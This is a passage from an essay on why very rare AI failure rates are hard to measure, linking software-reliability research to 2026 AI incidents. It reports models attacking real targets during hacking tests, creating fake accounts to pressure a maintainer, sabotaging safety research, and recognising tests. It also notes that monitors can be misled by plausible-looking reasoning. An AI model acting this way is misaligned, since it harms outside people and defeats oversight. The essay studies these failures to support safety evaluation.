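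Extrapolation would reduce the number of tests needed, but the tests would still have to be realistic. With a thousandfold extrapolation, the largest Jones and colleagues tested, the operator would still need millions of tests, and the forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An error of that size means some extra complaints for the shop, but at the plant it could mean a release every 270 years instead of every 2,700, and nobody would notice the error until a release happened.

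### The same dispute in software engineering

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight control program that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies running continuously, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

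Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than people use them. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure, at the same reliability, falls to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. The simulated chemical plant relies on this exception. They also gave two warnings that apply to AI agents: slower systems usually take longer to run each input, and checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

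They also examined an early form of extrapolation, in which engineers fix each bug as they find it, plot the failure rate after each fix and extend the line. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight control standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

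Butler and Finelli were just as sceptical of estimates that used a system's internal structure. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version gives a wrong answer to one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the versions tend to make the same mistakes, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

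In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, no practical experiment could reveal these extra joint failures. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a century would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

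ARC's example of three independent conditions relies on the same multiplication, which is why ARC wants explanations to include any connections between conditions. Butler and Finelli saw little hope of deriving such connections for software, because programming errors arise in people's minds. In a neural network, any such connections are at least in the weights, so their argument doesn't rule out ARC's plan. But they also point out that a method can be accurate for moderately rare failures and wrong for extremely rare ones, and that no feasible experiment would show this. That problem applies to checking mechanistic estimates as much as extreme value forecasts.

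The Bayesian version of the argument starts with someone who considers every possible failure rate equally likely, then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing. They should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without a failure. To be confident that it will run for a million hours without failing, they need to observe well over a million failure-free hours or have some other reason for confidence.

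Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a failure rate that they can measure by testing or stop trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment, and found neither option appealing. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends mathematical proof and systems simple enough to allow it. That advice is hard to follow for a neural network with billions of parameters, but the plant's operator could follow it for the equipment around the agent. A simple mechanical interlock that prevents the release would make an otherwise disastrous error recoverable. The operator could then tolerate a failure rate closer to 10⁻⁵ from the agent.

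Other specialists also saw a limited role for statistics. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the same difficulty and describes how industrial standards have dealt with it. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for systems in its highest safety class, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Another standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as how fast engineers find bugs, because the available methods didn't give trustworthy results.

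### How the setting changes the rate

Recent incidents with AI agents show how much a failure rate can depend on the situation. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the models in these tests access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no real-world harm.

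Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports two searches of records from Claude models. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate was four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

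These figures are only roughly comparable, because the incidents differ and a search can miss some. But most of the difference comes from what Anthropic and AISI counted. A hacking test with internet access gives a model far more opportunity to attack a real target than most other tasks. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If so, the 21% is a poor guide to the risk for an office worker, as is the one in 120 million for a company that uses Claude to test its defences. Reports of single incidents are even less informative about rates. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warned readers not to infer from its reports how often its models misbehave.

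The form of a test also matters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident for AISI with simulated tools. In the incident, Mythos 5 had worked from a summary of its earlier steps, as models often do in long tasks. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

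With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. A developer who tested these models only with questions would have greatly underestimated how often they attack.

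### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 new simulated hacking scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
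| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models with zeros at the bottom, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier.

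The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, that is, whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment and how much to better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. Anthropic's own replay showed a similar gap in attack rates. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

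A simple model shows why the measured rates can't settle this. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests and never attacks in those, and attacks in a share *f* of the rest. Its measured attack rate is then

(1 − *r*) × *f*.

Mythos 5.1's attack rate of 0.3% could mean that it recognises no tests and attacks in 0.3% of all tests, or that it recognises 99% of tests and attacks in 30% of the rest. For recognition to explain the whole improvement from 60%, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise about 99.5% of the tests. That is a lot to require, so it would be wrong to dismiss the improvement as an illusion, but recognition could easily account for part of it.

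Recognition also weakens the bound from a clean run of tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer would normally conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the bound on its failure rate in that case is 1%. The developer can't simply discard the recognised tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The tests it fails to recognise may also be unusual in other ways, for example because they offer less temptation.

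Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be higher than it would be in a real exercise. However, Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated during the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

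Looking inside the model would not necessarily solve this problem. If a model recognises every input in a distribution as a test and behaves well, its failure probability under that distribution is low, and even a perfect mechanistic estimate would be low too. The analysis would help only if the distribution also contained inputs that the model takes for real use, as in the example of the year 2032, or if it revealed that the model checks whether it is being tested. Records of real use are more useful here than additional tests, if the failures are recoverable.

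### Checking outputs during use

Developers can also rely less on estimates by having a simpler, trusted model check each output before it takes effect. Critics of ARC's programme have argued that this would deal with most of the problems that tail-risk estimation is meant to solve, at least if the catastrophe detector is small enough to run on every output.

Suppose an agent attempts something catastrophic once in a million uses, and the checker misses 1% of such attempts. Then only one use in 100 million would lead to a catastrophe. To show that the checker misses less than 1%, testers need to plant about 300 attempts and see it catch them all. That is feasible, whereas establishing the same catastrophe rate by testing the agent directly would take 300 million runs without a catastrophe.

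But this calculation is correct only if the checker catches the agent's real attempts as reliably as the planted ones. The agent and the checker may be fooled by the same things, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues say that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor it uses to review records afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. But Kumari reports that, according to Anthropic, the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test. A checker that looks for signs of hacking, whatever reasons the model gives, may be harder to mislead.

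ARC replied that checking outputs doesn't make a model unlikely to attempt a catastrophe, which matters when there is no safe alternative to a blocked action. The critics accepted this point but noted that both approaches need a robust detector if developers train the model against it.

ARC agrees, but thinks that a detector with even a one in a million chance of catching any particular catastrophe could be good enough for estimation. Such a detector would be useless for blocking bad outputs. Checking outputs live requires a much better detector, but it doesn't require a theory of how to estimate tiny probabilities, and developers can do it now.

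### Failure rates in safety cases

AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Some safety cases don't require estimating very small probabilities of failure. For example, in November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system can't carry out cyberattacks. If a model fails at a task even when testers help it as much as they can, the developer doesn't need to estimate how often it would attempt it. A moderate number of well-designed tests may be enough.

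A developer can't make that argument about a model that can carry out the attack, and must instead show that the model will rarely try, that safeguards will stop it, or both. AISI's example from May 2025 is about safeguards against misuse.

Most published rates of attempted misbehaviour are far too high to count as tail estimates. In 2026, AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. AISI advised caution because models increasingly recognise tests and its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. These figures can show that one model is worse than another in a tempting situation, but not that a model's failure rate in ordinary use is below 10⁻⁵, let alone 10⁻⁹.

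All the rates for commercial models in these 2026 reports come from counting what the models did, not from mechanistic estimates. A developer who needs to argue for a rate of 10⁻⁹ today therefore has to rely on limits to what the model can do and on independent safeguards, as well as on tests.
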